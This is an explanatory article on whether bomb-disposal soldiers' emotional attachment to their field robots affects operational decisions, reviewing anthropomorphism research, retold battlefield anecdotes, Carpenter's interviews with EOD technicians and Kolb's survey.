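# Emotional attachment to field robots and its effect on operators' decisions

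## Field robots, the people who operate them, and what attachment means

A field robot is a mobile robot that people use outside the laboratory for dangerous work such as bomb disposal, scouting, carrying supplies or evacuating the wounded. Most field robots on land are uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), low machines that move on tracks, wheels or, more recently, legs, and carry cameras and often an arm. Soldiers and bomb technicians have named these machines, repaired them after explosions and sometimes held funerals for them. Some researchers and officers think this attachment is dangerous because a soldier might take a risk to save a machine. Others see the names and funerals as harmless play, and still others argue that a bond with the robot makes a crew work better.

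Much of the research comes from explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military and police work of finding bombs and making them safe. EOD teams came to use more robots as improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that insurgents often hide beside roads, became more common. *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013), a dissertation based on interviews with 23 American EOD personnel, cites figures that attribute to IEDs over 70 percent of American combat casualties in Iraq in 2007 and half of those in Afghanistan. By about 2010, there were some 3,000 tactical robots in the two countries. Ukraine's forces now also use large numbers of ground robots, for a wider range of jobs.

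### A bomb-disposal mission

The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), follows the international mine-action standard in dividing a disposal task into five phases. First, the team arrives and asks initial questions. Second, it questions people in more detail and assesses the threat. Third, it weighs its options and makes a plan. Fourth, it carries out the plan. Finally, it disposes of what remains and writes a report.

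Operators plan at a control point outside the danger area. GICHD warns them not to plan while standing next to the device, where the stress is worse and the device may go off. It also ranks courses of action by risk, preferring remote methods to semi-remote ones, and both to manual work.

If the team has a robot, the robot usually goes first. An operator drives it towards the device from a workstation, often in or near the team's vehicle, and turns and zooms its cameras to inspect the device. The robot may carry a gripping arm, a wire cutter and a disruptor, which is a barrel that fires into the device to break it apart before it can detonate. The operator can use these to separate the parts of the bomb, or have the robot set down an explosive charge and back away. Everyone then waits in case the device is still live, and even when the mission has gone well, a person usually has to walk up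 to confirm that it is safe. GICHD explains that a robot lets the operator do several things to the device remotely with only one waiting period at the end. By hand or with ropes and lines, the team would need to wait after each step.

The robot often runs into trouble. It loses its radio link, gets stuck, or tangles itself in the tube meant to set off the charge, a problem one team leader described to Carpenter. Someone then has to fetch the robot or do the job without it. In American military teams this is normally the team leader, who walks up in a heavy protective suit while the others keep in contact from a distance. Bomb technicians call this "the long walk". HowStuffWorks' *How Controlled Detonations Work* describes hands-on work as a last resort. Civilian mine-clearance practice is stricter. GICHD accepts that an operator may have to approach a device, but advises against neutralising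 it by hand at all.

### A machine to lose in a person's place

Carpenter writes that the key purpose of EOD robots is to keep people away from danger, which lowers the chance of injury or death. If a bomb goes off, the team loses a robot rather than a person. The same reasoning still applied in 2026, when the US Department of Homeland Security tested a four-legged robot with first responders in El Paso. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) quotes the program manager, Byung Hee Kim, on places where sending a bomb technician forward "creates unnecessary risk".

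The Seattle police bomb squad paid $360,000 for its version of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). It joined five tracked robots. Some of the squad's older machines are nearly 20 years old, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). A squad that keeps a robot for two decades has time to get used to it and financial reasons to look after it.

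The Seattle robot also shows the difference between teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance and sees through its cameras, and autonomy, in which the robot's software selects its next action. Seattle's operators can have Spot open a door, enter a room and lift a suspected bomb into a container from nearly a mile away, but the police told the public that it does not use AI to make independent decisions. Bloomberg (2025) reports that the same model can autonomously perform maintenance checks, detect gas leaks and inspect faulty equipment in other jobs. Many robots fall between the two, and Carpenter describes the EOD robots of her period as either fully remote-controlled or semiautonomous.

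Teleoperation somewhat complicates attachment because the robot has no judgment of its own to admire or distrust. When it reaches carefully around a wire, the operator is the one being careful. The operator controls everything the robot does on purpose, but sees the scene through a video feed, which makes it hard to know exactly where the robot is or whether it is about to tip over.

### Attachment and what can be mistaken for it

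A technician who pats a robot and calls it "buddy" could be expressing several different states, and they don't have the same consequences.

Attachment is an emotional tie to a particular robot, so that its loss hurts and a replacement is not fully equivalent. The clearest military example of this kind of tie is between handlers and their dogs. When Carpenter wrote, the US military classed its working dogs as equipment, the same category as its robots. A spokesman for the air base at Lackland rejected the comparison: "You can walk away from a damaged tank, but not your dog." Another dog of the same breed and training would not replace the first the way an identical tank would. A crew is attached to its robot in this sense if a new unit of the same model, working just as well, would not fully make up for the loss. The robot cannot return the attachment.

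Carpenter draws on the psychologist John Bowlby, whose attachment theory holds that a threat drives people to seek closeness to supportive others. Time spent close together strengthens the bond. Bomb disposal involves both threat and long hours with a robot, but researchers still need to show that a robot ever counts as a "supportive other." Momentary sympathy for a robot is not enough to show attachment. Carpenter discusses an experiment in which people felt bad when they watched someone torture Pleo, a toy-like robot dinosaur. She points out that the participants who met Pleo beforehand had only ten minutes with it, too little time to form a strong bond.

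Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, imagine a robot that moves away when a person walks up to it. One observer might conclude that the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. Both have anthropomorphized the robot, which does not require being fond of it. Phillips and de Visser distinguish anthropomorphism, which happens in the observer's mind, from humanlikeness, which is a property of the design. They use "emergent anthropomorphism" for cases where people attribute human traits to a machine that nobody designed to look human. A bomb-disposal robot on tracks, with a claw and a camera mast, is such a machine.

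Naming a robot is a further step removed from attachment. It is a form of personification, which means presenting a thing as a person through a name, story or character, and people do it very easily. In a study of Roomba vacuum cleaners that Carpenter cites, just over two-thirds of the participants had named theirs, but it would be rash to infer from this that they would grieve its loss.

Self-extension means experiencing the robot as part of one's own body or person. The consumer researcher Russell Belk argued in 1988 that people extend their sense of self into things they control, alter or make their own. Tools are an obvious case. In a US Army recruitment video from 2010, a staff sergeant says his team calls its robot "mini-Dean" after its driver, Dean. The nickname implies a smaller copy of the driver, but in the same video Dean calls the robot the team's fourth member, as if it were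 a colleague. Someone who experiences a robot as an extension of his hands may be furious to lose it, but he has lost an ability rather than a companion. An experiment by Victoria Groom and colleagues suggests that people extend themselves more readily into robots that look less human, which would favour self-extension in current bomb-disposal work.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something whose failure could harm them. Performance trust is the belief that a machine is capable and reliable. Moral trust is the belief that it is sincere and ethical, which makes little sense for a remote-controlled gripper but becomes relevant once a machine talks or makes choices. Trust and attachment can occur separately. A technician can trust a gripper to hold an explosive charge and feel nothing when the charge destroys the gripper, and some of the people Carpenter interviewed spoke warmly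 of robots whose radio links they expected to fail.

### Why people see a mind in a machine

The most widely cited account of anthropomorphism is the three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). People anthropomorphize some things more than others, and the theory tries to explain when they will do so.

The first factor is the knowledge that comes to mind, which the theory calls "elicited agent knowledge". People can't see the inner causes of another being's behaviour, so they infer them, and their richest source is what they know about themselves and other humans. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review centred on children and voice assistants, describes this as the same kind of reasoning that people use on each other. The more easily knowledge about humans comes to mind, and the better it seems to fit the machine, the more human the machine will appear. Knowledge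 of how the machine works can compete with this knowledge about humans.

People also see minds in things because they need to understand and predict their surroundings, a need called "effectance motivation". When a thing behaves erratically, they can explain what it does by supposing it has a mind. Waytz (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, names uncertainty about causes as one of the basic triggers for seeing minds, and Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, report that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. A faulty robot may therefore seem more alive than one that works.

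The last factor is the need for company, or "sociality motivation". People who lack human contact look for company elsewhere. *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, a paper that applies the theory to machines, adds that they may invent social connections when they cannot find them. Carpenter reports that participants' loneliness affected how much they felt for the robot in the Pleo experiment.

Movement alone can make an object seem alive. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people rectangles that stretched and contracted as they crossed a screen. The viewers were surprised and, without prompting, described an animal crawling. In the other classic experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed an animation of two triangles and a disk moving around a rectangle. Viewers told remarkably similar stories of bullying, chasing and escape. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023)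 reviews the decades of work that followed. Self-propulsion is a strong cue that something is alive. When an object starts to move without a visible push, viewers see an inner source of energy, and sudden changes of speed or direction strengthen the impression. Even human newborns distinguish an object that starts moving by itself from one that doesn't, provided they see the motion begin. Newly hatched chicks are also sensitive to self-produced motion.

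Parovel takes this as support for a "life detector" built into vision, which would explain why the impression survives in adults who know they are watching shapes. Some researchers object that self-propulsion alone is ambiguous, and that people infer a mind only once the movement seems to have a goal. Also, when a viewer describes a triangle as "angry", researchers can't tell how much the viewer saw and how much they inferred afterwards. Later experiments partly avoid this problem by measuring performance, such as how well people spot one shape chasing another in a crowd of moving shapes. People miss the chase when the pursuer strays more than about 30 degrees from the direct line. A bomb-disposal robot meets even the stricter standard, because its movement seems to have a goal. It sets off, stops, turns and heads for the suspicious object, and the person controlling it may be out of sight.

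On the three-factor theory, a crew of three on a long deployment with that robot should anthropomorphize it a good deal. They are far from their families and want company. The robot sometimes loses its signal and does something inexplicable when their safety depends on what it does next. It also reaches, grips and looks while doing a job that one of them would otherwise do, so they can easily compare it to a person. One technician told Carpenter that he saw the robot moving "seemingly on its own".

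Other factors, though, should make crews less likely to anthropomorphize their robots. The crew repairs the robot and knows how it works, and Phillips and de Visser expect such understanding to limit how much people attribute human traits to it over time. EOD teams are also known for being close, which should reduce the loneliness. If the theory is right, a teammate watching from the truck should be more inclined to see a character in the robot than the driver, who controls it and knows why it turned left. The driver should be more inclined to see himself in it. As a theory of anthropomorphism, it gives a reason why a crew might talk to its robot, but it doesn't predict whether they would do anything differently for its sake.

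### Four decisions

"Operational judgment" covers four decisions: whom or what to expose to danger, how far to rely on a machine, when to stop it, and when to give it up. Attachment could affect some of these but not others, so the evidence has to address each one separately.

- **Exposing a person or the robot.** Either can go to the device, and attachment would do its worst damage if a technician went in order to spare the machine. Walking out to recover a stuck robot is harder to interpret. The technician may care about it, or may simply need it to finish the job.
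- **Risking the robot for a mission gain.** Here no human life is on the other side of the scale. The operator could pull on an unknown part to learn what it does, and might lose the robot. Affection could make the operator hold back, but so could the price of a new one or the loss of the only robot on the team.
- **Supervising its output.** Someone has to decide how closely to check what the robot reports or does. The danger is over-reliance, which means following a machine further than its reliability justifies. With a purely teleoperated robot there is little to supervise beyond the sensors and one's own driving, so this decision grows in importance with autonomy.
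- **Switching it off.** This includes shutting a machine down, scrapping it and leaving it behind. It is also the only one of the four that carries over almost unchanged to a software agent, an AI program that carries out tasks over many steps and has no body to send towards a bomb.

A result about one of these decisions is weak evidence about the others, because the consequences differ. A volunteer in a laboratory gives up nothing by hesitating to switch off a friendly robot, but a team leader who holds back a robot may have to put on a bomb suit and approach the device in person.

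## The case that attachment endangers soldiers and missions

People who see attachment as a danger argue that a bomb-disposal robot protects its crew only if the crew is willing to lose it. A technician attached to the robot may hold it back from the work the army bought it for, or go out under fire to retrieve it. Either choice brings a person closer to danger to protect a machine meant to keep people away from it. Much of the alarm goes back to a few stories from Iraq and one from an American test range. Writers have retold them for nearly twenty years, and some have changed a good deal in the retelling.

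### Where the stories come from

In 2007 the journalist Joel Garreau described in *The Washington Post* a test of a mine-clearing robot at a US Army site in southern Arizona. Hoijtink and Tröstl retell the scene in *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*. The robot was five feet long and looked like a stick insect. Each time it set off a mine, it lost a limb, got up and looked for the next one, until it was dragging itself forward on its last leg. A colonel then stopped the test, calling it "inhumane." This puzzled the physicist who had designed the robot, because it was doing exactly what he had programmed it to do.

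Their retelling doesn't name the colonel or date the test. Nothing in it suggests that he had worked with the robot before, so his reaction looks more like the momentary sympathy people felt for the toy dinosaur Pleo than like attachment. Also, no one's safety depended on continuing the test.

Garreau also reported the best attested of these stories, which has a named witness, a place and a month. Kolb (2012) repeats it at the start of his dissertation, *Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments*. Ted Bogosh, a Marine master sergeant, ran a robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad. In January 2005, a Navy bomb technician brought in a box containing the remains of a robot he called Scooby-Doo. The biggest piece was the head, which held the camera and had a record of the robot's missions painted on its side. Bogosh told him that the robot was beyond repair and offered him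 a new one. The technician was visibly upset and said he wanted Scooby-Doo back. This is attachment in the strict sense, because a working replacement did not make up for the loss.

Other versions differ in the details. Colin Angle, then chief executive of the manufacturer iRobot, told a technology conference that Scooby-Doo had completed 35 missions, as Rothstein reported in *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots*. Boston Magazine's *Heavy Mettle* puts the number at 18 and says the unit was a Marine one. It also quotes iRobot's Helen Greiner, who had heard from a colonel that "when a robot dies you don't have to send a letter to its mother". In Brookings' *Robots at War*, an essay by the defence analyst Peter Singer, a Navy chief petty officer writes nearly the same line after his unit loses a robot. These differences don't undermine the core of the Scooby-Doo story, although the company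 selling the robots was among those telling it. In every version, the crew sent the robot to the bomb and grieved afterwards, and nobody took a risk for it.

The most famous story, the robot funeral at the US base at Taji, north of Baghdad, has much weaker support. It comes from a Reddit discussion in September 2013, after PBS NewsHour covered Carpenter's interviews with bomb technicians. One user wrote that "some of the grunts I worked with" had lost a MARCbot, a small robot with a camera on a mast. He said they gave it a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart, the medal for troops wounded or killed by the enemy, and buried it with a 21-gun salute. Schroeder quotes the comment in *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots*. The user did not name the robot or say he had been at the funeral, but he wrote that "some people got upset about it".

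According to Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* (2013), the funeral comment was a reply to another Reddit user, who was mourning a robot called Boomer and blamed its loss on an Iraqi militia. Later writers merged the two robots. In *How humans bond with robot colleagues* (2018), Gorvett writes that soldiers buried Boomer at Taji in 2013. In *Requiem for a War Robot* (2022), González adds an open grave, a bugler playing "Taps" and a temperature of 114 degrees. But the Reddit comments were posted in 2013, and American combat forces had left Iraq by the end of 2011.

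Something like the funeral may still have happened. Four years before the Reddit discussion, Singer mentioned a military funeral for a robot in an interview for Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*. Harper's quotes a researcher, evidently Carpenter, who recalled that bomb technicians would say "they had a funeral for it". Newsweek (2014) also attributes the accounts of gun salutes and medals to Carpenter's interviews. So the claim that some crews held funerals has more than one source, but the details of the Taji ceremony rest on one anonymous, second-hand comment.

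The accounts of improvised medals are easier to believe. In 2007, Garreau described medals and "battlefield promotions", and Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* reported honorary promotions and Purple Hearts. Kolb later found soldiers who said they had decorated their own robots.

Only one of these stories describes a specific rescue. Singer, whose book *Wired for War* came out in 2009, told Live Science about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. The article attributes this to his bond with the robot, but gives no name, unit or date, and does not quote the soldier on why he ran. It also says insurgents were capturing bomb-disposal robots for their own use, which would have given him a military reason to retrieve it.

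StrategyPage's *The Baghdad Droid Hospital* (2007) makes a broader claim. It reports that when insurgents in Iraq began shooting at the robots, American troops responded by treating them as "one of the team". The troops provided covering fire for robots, recovered damaged ones and avoided sending them on suicide missions "unless it's really important". If this was common, it matters more than robot funerals, because it concerns what soldiers did while the robots were still in use. However, StrategyPage names no witnesses, and some of these habits would make sense for any equipment that a unit expected to need the next day.

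### From daily care to a changed decision

The argument that attachment is dangerous links such stories in a causal chain. A crew depends on its robot and looks after it every day, so its members begin to see the machine as having a character. They come to feel that destroying the robot would wrong it. When the robot is in danger, someone hesitates to send it forward or tries to rescue it.

Operators depend on their robots, and each knows that a working robot spares him from having to walk up to a bomb himself. Soldiers' care for the robots is also well documented. StrategyPage reports that some soldiers in Iraq became known as "droid medics" for their battlefield repairs, and that the military's robot repair facility there fixed about 400 machines a week.

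There is also good evidence that people see personalities in robots. Mark Del Giorno, an engineering executive at General Dynamics Robotic Systems, told Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005) that "you start to associate personalities with each of them". He attributed this to mechanical differences, such as steering that might be a little loose. He also said he was too close to the code to think of the robots as people, as one would expect if technical knowledge limits anthropomorphism. A Marine told González about a robot nicknamed Johnny 5 that had survived so many bombs that its team drew tattoos on it with marker pens. When a bomb destroyed it, each member reportedly took home a tattooed part.

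The step from giving a robot a character to giving it moral weight is less secure. The clearest support for it is the colonel's word "inhumane". Gorvett's reasoning is that soldiers who see robots as people may feel they owe them the same protection. But crews can also see a robot as a bad character. Another Marine told González about an "obnoxious" machine that accelerated for no reason and drove itself into ditches beside suspected bombs. His team eventually blew it up by driving it over a pressure plate on purpose. (His description of the robot's faults is almost word for word a Reddit comment that Schroeder quotes, so the two accounts are probably the same story.) That crew anthropomorphized its robot as much as any other, and seems to have enjoyed destroying it. Gratitude or affection seems to be what protects a robot, so the argument again depends on soldiers' reliance on the machine.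 Singer said of the technician who wanted Scooby-Doo back that the machine "has saved him time and time again".

Singer's runner and StrategyPage's account of covering fire support the last step, hesitation or rescue. In 2010, an audience at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, gave Kolb a scenario that illustrates the worry from a squad leader's position. Enemy fighters are hiding in a cave. The leader can send in the squad's robot, "Sergeant Battlebot", which has disarmed more than two dozen bombs, or Private Johnson, whom everybody dislikes and whose carelessness has endangered the others. A new robot would take over 60 days to arrive, and a new private less than 24 hours. Kolb notes that the prevailing military view puts a human life above equipment every time, but he worries that leaders who regard a robot as a valued member of the team may not use it as intended. The scenario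 is invented, and even if a leader sent Johnson, the reason could be the two-month wait for another robot rather than attachment.

No single story shows every step from dependence on a robot to attachment to a risky decision. The Scooby-Doo story includes dependence, a robot treated as a character, and grief, but the grief came after the mission. The colonel showed moral concern and stopped the test, but there is no sign that he depended on the robot. Singer's soldier took a deadly risk, but nobody reports what he felt.

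### Human-like names and human-like bodies

If the danger begins when people see a robot as a someone, designers and armies might be able to discourage them from doing so. *Who's Johnny?* (Darling, 2015) focuses on framing, the words used to introduce a robot, such as a personal name or a backstory. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, reports that framing affected how people perceived and treated robots in an experiment in her lab. She does not want to ban human-like framing, because it can help people accept a robot that is meant to be a companion. In the military, as Hoijtink and Tröstl summarise her concern, soldiers might extend "leave no man behind" to robots, which would defeat the purpose of having them there. She proposes using framing to distinguish between these two uses.

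That rule is sensible for manufacturers, but it has less effect on crews, who can paint the robots themselves. Singer remarked that the robots in Iraq "aren't designed to promote intimacy", and soldiers bonded with them anyway. An army can issue a robot under a serial number, but it can't easily stop the crew from giving it a name like Scooby-Doo.

Matthias Scheutz, who studies human-robot interaction at Tufts University, is concerned that the bond is one-sided. A soldier who risks his life for a comrade can usually expect the comrade to do the same for him, but a robot has no loyalty to him, however much he feels he owes it. Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022), in *Examining attachment to robots*, which Scheutz co-wrote, rank the possible harms. The mildest is that people use the robot less well than they could. One-sided emotional bonds, deception, and influence that the person does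 not notice are more serious. They look for ways to reduce the harm while keeping the benefits of attachment, and do not conclude that people should avoid it altogether.

They are writing about social robots, and a silent gripper on tracks has few ways to influence anyone. The "benign" harm is therefore the relevant one for bomb disposal, where it may not be benign, because using the robot less can mean sending a person. The other harms would become more relevant if field robots began to talk. In 2007, StrategyPage described a proposal to give them speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and predicted that this would strengthen the bond.

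In *Military robots should not look like a humans*, the legal scholars Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) describe two threats posed by humanlike robots. One, the "epistemological threat", is mistaken identity. If some of the upright figures on a battlefield are robots, a soldier who sees a figure in the distance has to guess what it is. Because a robot could kill him at close range, he has a reason to shoot early, and some of the figures he shoots at will be people. The confusion could also help a soldier who deliberately shot a civilian, since he could claim that he took the victim for a robot. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact can negate the intent that a crime requires.

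Under the law of war, a human-looking robot would be equipment. The enemy could lawfully attack it, and it could never have combatant or prisoner-of-war status. An army would have to mark such robots with its own symbols. Making one resemble a civilian, a wounded person or a medic would be perfidy, which is a war crime. Mamak and Kowalczewska accept that disguising robots as soldiers could in theory be a lawful ruse, but they think such disguises would make it harder for both sides to attack only legitimate targets.

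Unlike the preceding points, what Mamak and Kowalczewska call the "patient threat" depends on soldiers' feelings for robots. In moral philosophy, a patient is a being that others can wrong. Mamak and Kowalczewska fear that soldiers who know a robot is a machine will still respond to its human features, and hesitate to sacrifice it or leave it behind when people are in danger. In combat, even a short hesitation could be fatal. They cite a dilemma experiment in which some participants were reluctant to sacrifice a robot to save people. They add that in countries with a legal duty to rescue, refusing to destroy a robot to save people could be a crime.

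Mamak and Kowalczewska's military examples are the robot funerals, for which they cite an article from September 2013, the same month as the Reddit comments. The machines in those stories looked like toy trucks and miniature tanks. Mamak and Kowalczewska acknowledge that people also become attached to robots that don't look human, and they cite Darling's view that movement may trigger the response. They conclude that giving up the human shape would remove almost all of the epistemological threat but only limit the patient threat. They also wrote that no human-like military robots were yet on the battlefield. Their recommendation therefore addresses mistaken identity well but offers little to a bomb-disposal team whose robot already has tracks and no face.

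*Anthropomorphic warbots and artificial humanity* (2025), a conference paper, replies that a universal ban on anthropomorphism would be "impractical and undesirable" because attributing human traits to things is a deeply ingrained way of making sense of them. Human likeness might also help soldiers trust a robot that uses AI, and could make the robot easier to understand. For example, if a robot turns its head before it changes direction, the people walking beside it can see where it is about to go. The paper grants that human likeness may cause confusion and injustice in war. It proposes "responsible anthropomorphism", which treats robots that use force, robots that assist soldiers and robots that are themselves victims as separate cases.

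Human shape also has practical advantages because stairs, doors and existing equipment fit human bodies, as Mamak and Kowalczewska themselves point out. The benefit for trust is less certain. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, warns that effective human-like AI is "easier said than done" because the way people interact also depends on culture and social setting. Trust also helps a crew only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

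### How often, and with what effect

These anecdotes can't show how common attachment is, because a crew that loses a robot and just requests another has little to post about. A September 2011 survey by Kolb gives a rough idea. He questioned several hundred people, mostly from the US Army, who had worked with ground robots or drones. He expected to find emotional bonds, but only 34 percent had named their robot, 6 percent had given it a rank, and 7 percent had awarded it a medal or badge. Among those who mainly used ground robots, the figures for names and ranks were somewhat higher, at 42 and 9 percent. Of the 172 names respondents supplied, just 38 were typical human names.

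Kolb concluded that soldiers showed "little to no proclivity to bond with their robots", and that most would readily let one be destroyed to save a service member's life. His respondents were volunteers, many of whom had followed a link on an Army web portal, so the percentages may not hold for the Army as a whole. Still, the results make it unlikely that decorating robots was widespread.

Even a better count of names and medals wouldn't show whether attachment changed anyone's decision without knowing what the same crew would have done with a robot it didn't care about. Singer's soldier might have run out for any robot, and StrategyPage's troops might have given covering fire to a truck. Hesitation is even harder to detect because it produces no dramatic event. If a team leader leaves a favourite robot in the vehicle and walks to the bomb himself, an observer can't tell whether he was protecting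 the robot or its battery had died.

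## The case that operators see robots as expendable tools

A team leader presumably knows why they left the robot in the truck, even if an outsider can't tell. Carpenter's dissertation is the most detailed record of what bomb technicians say about their robots, and the best support for the view that attachment is harmless. On this view, the robot is a tool, crews give robots names and medals to amuse themselves, and they send the robot when somebody or something has to approach the bomb.

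### Twenty-three interviews

Carpenter recruited her participants between March and August 2011. She posted on Facebook and LinkedIn, emailed military ordnance companies, and put up fliers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee shops near bases. She offered $35 for an hour. Volunteers had to have trained with robots and used them in a military setting over a period of time, and experience with drones alone did not count. She had not set out to study only bomb technicians, but her first contact came from the local EOD community and referrals from earlier participants worked best, so all 23 participants worked in EOD. Twenty-two were men. On average, participants were 34 years old and had served for 13 years. Most had served in the Army.

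Each person answered a questionnaire and then spoke with Carpenter for about 40 minutes. Nine of the interviews took place in coffee shops and 14 over Skype. Carpenter asked 12 set questions and followed up on whatever seemed important. She asked everyone what a robot is at both the start and the end. She and a fellow doctoral student then read the transcripts separately and tagged each answer, starting from a list of 38 codes based on earlier research into human-robot teams. They compared their readings, refined the codes and grouped them into themes.

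Two serving technicians checked the results. One, a team leader whom Carpenter calls Jeremy, asked her to soften his remark that "you always have problems with them" by changing "always" to "can". All the names are pseudonyms, including the robots'. Carpenter told Holland Michel in *The Professor of Robot Love*, an interview for the Center for the Study of the Drone, that the EOD community is so small a robot's name might have identified its operator.

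Interviews like these are good for finding out how people talk and think about their robots. Carpenter considered 23 people enough because the later interviews produced nothing new, which is a reason to believe she had heard the main themes. But the interviews are weak evidence of how common each theme is among technicians.

### A tool called Elly

Nobody hesitated when Carpenter asked what a robot is, and every written definition included "tool", "device", "machine" or some form of "mechanical". Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said that teams use robots "because they're expendable". Omar had told visiting engineers that if his robot flipped over, he didn't want it to right itself until he told it to, which suggests that he wanted a tool he could control rather than a companion.

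Yet the same group spoke about robots in ways that Carpenter did not hear them speak about their other everyday tools. She calls this the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". Operators rely on the robot as a critical tool, but they need to know exactly where it will fail. They also define it as a machine but sometimes treat it as something else, without settled rules for doing so.

Many operators described the robot as an extension of themselves. David, a 22-year-old Army sergeant, called it "just an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine with a long career, said, partly as a joke, that you could tell an operator's attitudes from the way his robot worked. When Carpenter asked Jed, a Navy senior chief, to design the perfect bomb-disposal robot, he said he wanted a complete avatar of himself, with all his abilities and perhaps some bionic improvements.

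Others saw the robot as a mascot or an animal. Wade named his Fido "'cuz it was like a dog". He kept it clean, charged its batteries, stowed it safely, and said he took as good care of it as he did of his team members. He also gave a practical reason for this care. If anything happened to the robot, he said, "it was your turn".

A few operators talked as if the robot were a person. Brady's team called their tracked robot Elly, and he would coax it with "C'mon honey" while using it to take a device apart. He washed it down back at base, and said robots were "part of the family, almost". Connor's three-man team slept in a truck five or six nights a week, with a robot in the centre aisle. The youngest member named it Danielle so that he would "have a woman to cuddle with at night".

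Holland Michel writes in his introduction to the interview that soldiers "even fall in love with their robots". Carpenter told him that the soldier who described the Danielle arrangement was joking, and that she saw nothing wrong with it. The rest of Connor's story supports her view. When a bomb destroyed Danielle, "obviously she needed to be replaced", and the team voted on a name for the next robot. They usually chose the name of a film star or musician. If attachment means that a replacement is not fully equivalent, Connor's team showed little sign of attachment.

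Naming also depended on who was in the crew. Jed had served with a younger, larger team whose pranksters named some of the robots, and with an older team in which the subject "just kind of never came up". Both teams relied on robots for the same dangerous work. Whether a crew names its robots may therefore depend more on its sense of humour than on how much its members care for the machines.

Some participants felt no warmth towards their robots. Aaron said that the most common feeling towards them was "anger and frustration". His robots often lost their radio link, and occasionally one would start spinning in circles while driving towards a device, for no reason he could find. Mino, from the Air Force, remembered batteries that died and a robot that swerved out of control and banged into the wall. Both men described their robots as unpredictable and mainly seem to have found them irritating,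 although the three-factor theory predicts that unpredictable machines will seem more alive.

### What operators said about their decisions

Carpenter's central finding on operational judgment is that participants said neither danger to the robot nor the chance of losing it affected their decisions. This carries some weight because many of them had named their robots or felt something when they lost one. The finding would have been unsurprising if she had interviewed only people like Aaron.

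Brady gave the fullest answer when Carpenter asked whether he had ever felt that danger to the robot affected his decisions. "Yes and no," he said. He explained that technicians decide according to how dangerous a step is and how best to keep people out of it. On some missions, his team didn't know what would happen if they pulled on part of a device. They could have sent someone in a bomb suit to find out, but they sent the robot, and if it blew up, that was "much better than a human being". He didn't think he would miss a particular robot, since the team had spares. His "yes" referred to the trouble of learning a new robot's quirks.

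Jed described a "rush of feelings" after one of his robots had done what the team sent it to do and been destroyed in an explosion. He was angry, partly because the team was now "one step closer to having to get out of the truck". He was also a little melancholy about the "poor little fella", which had "given its life to save you". Most of all, he was glad that it was the robot and not one of the team.

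Ben, an Air Force sergeant, also spoke of a sense of loss, though he said it came nowhere near seeing a friend wounded. In Iraq, a bomb had gone off on a robot operated by someone he knew. The team brought back what Ben called the carcass, and the next day a sign appeared outside with the operator's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" It is hard to imagine anyone putting up that sign if the team had thought the operator did something wrong, because the joke depends on everyone agreeing that robots are there to be blown up.

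These accounts fit Kolb's survey, in which most respondents would readily have let a robot be destroyed to save a service member. But Carpenter's evidence about decisions is limited. None of her 12 set questions was about them, and the closest was about participants' feelings toward the robot they had worked with longest. Her question about a robot in danger was a follow-up, and she does not say how many people she asked. She writes that she had "less information" on whether social interactions with robots strongly influenced decisions, and recommends further research.

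Brady's example is also the easiest case, because the alternative to risking Elly was risking a person. It doesn't show whether he would have been more careful with Elly when no one's life was at stake. The interviews also don't show whether people who are fond of a robot check its work less carefully.

### How a report of no effect became a warning

In September 2013 the University of Washington publicised the research in an article by Armstrong, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. The article correctly reports that the soldiers told Carpenter the chance of losing the robot did not affect whether they sent it into danger. But it ends with a quotation from Carpenter that suggests the opposite: "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making."

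The two can be reconciled. Carpenter was talking about the more human-like and animal-like robots that the military was developing, and wondered how soldiers would treat them. Perhaps, too, none of her participants was attached strongly enough for it to matter. But the "will" goes beyond her data. It rests on a general belief about how attachment affects people, and the technicians she interviewed, including those who felt sad about a lost robot, reported no such effect.

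Press coverage gave Carpenter's warning much more prominence than her finding. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) followed its headline with the words "That's the conclusion of Julie Carpenter". It quoted her warning but left out what the soldiers had told her about their decisions. The University of Washington Magazine printed the warning a second time as a display quotation. It also included what looks like a version of Ben's story, but in this one the operator himself hangs a sign reading "why me" on his robot, so the team's joke at his expense becomes an expression of his grief. Carpenter's list, *Press coverage*, has more than 30 items from September 2013 alone, including an International Science Times headline saying that soldiers' attachment to robots "may affect decision-making in battle". Anyone who read only the coverage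 could easily have thought that she had found soldiers hesitating.

Carpenter later put the point as a question, which is closer to what her interviews can support. She turned her dissertation into a book, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (2016), and discussed it with the philosopher Patrick Lin in a Forbes interview, *Relationships with Robots* (2016). In the interview, she asks when a tie to a robot becomes distracting enough to cause a split second's hesitation. She suggests that future operators of more lifelike robots may hesitate, or may grow indifferent to using robots as extensions of their own bodies.

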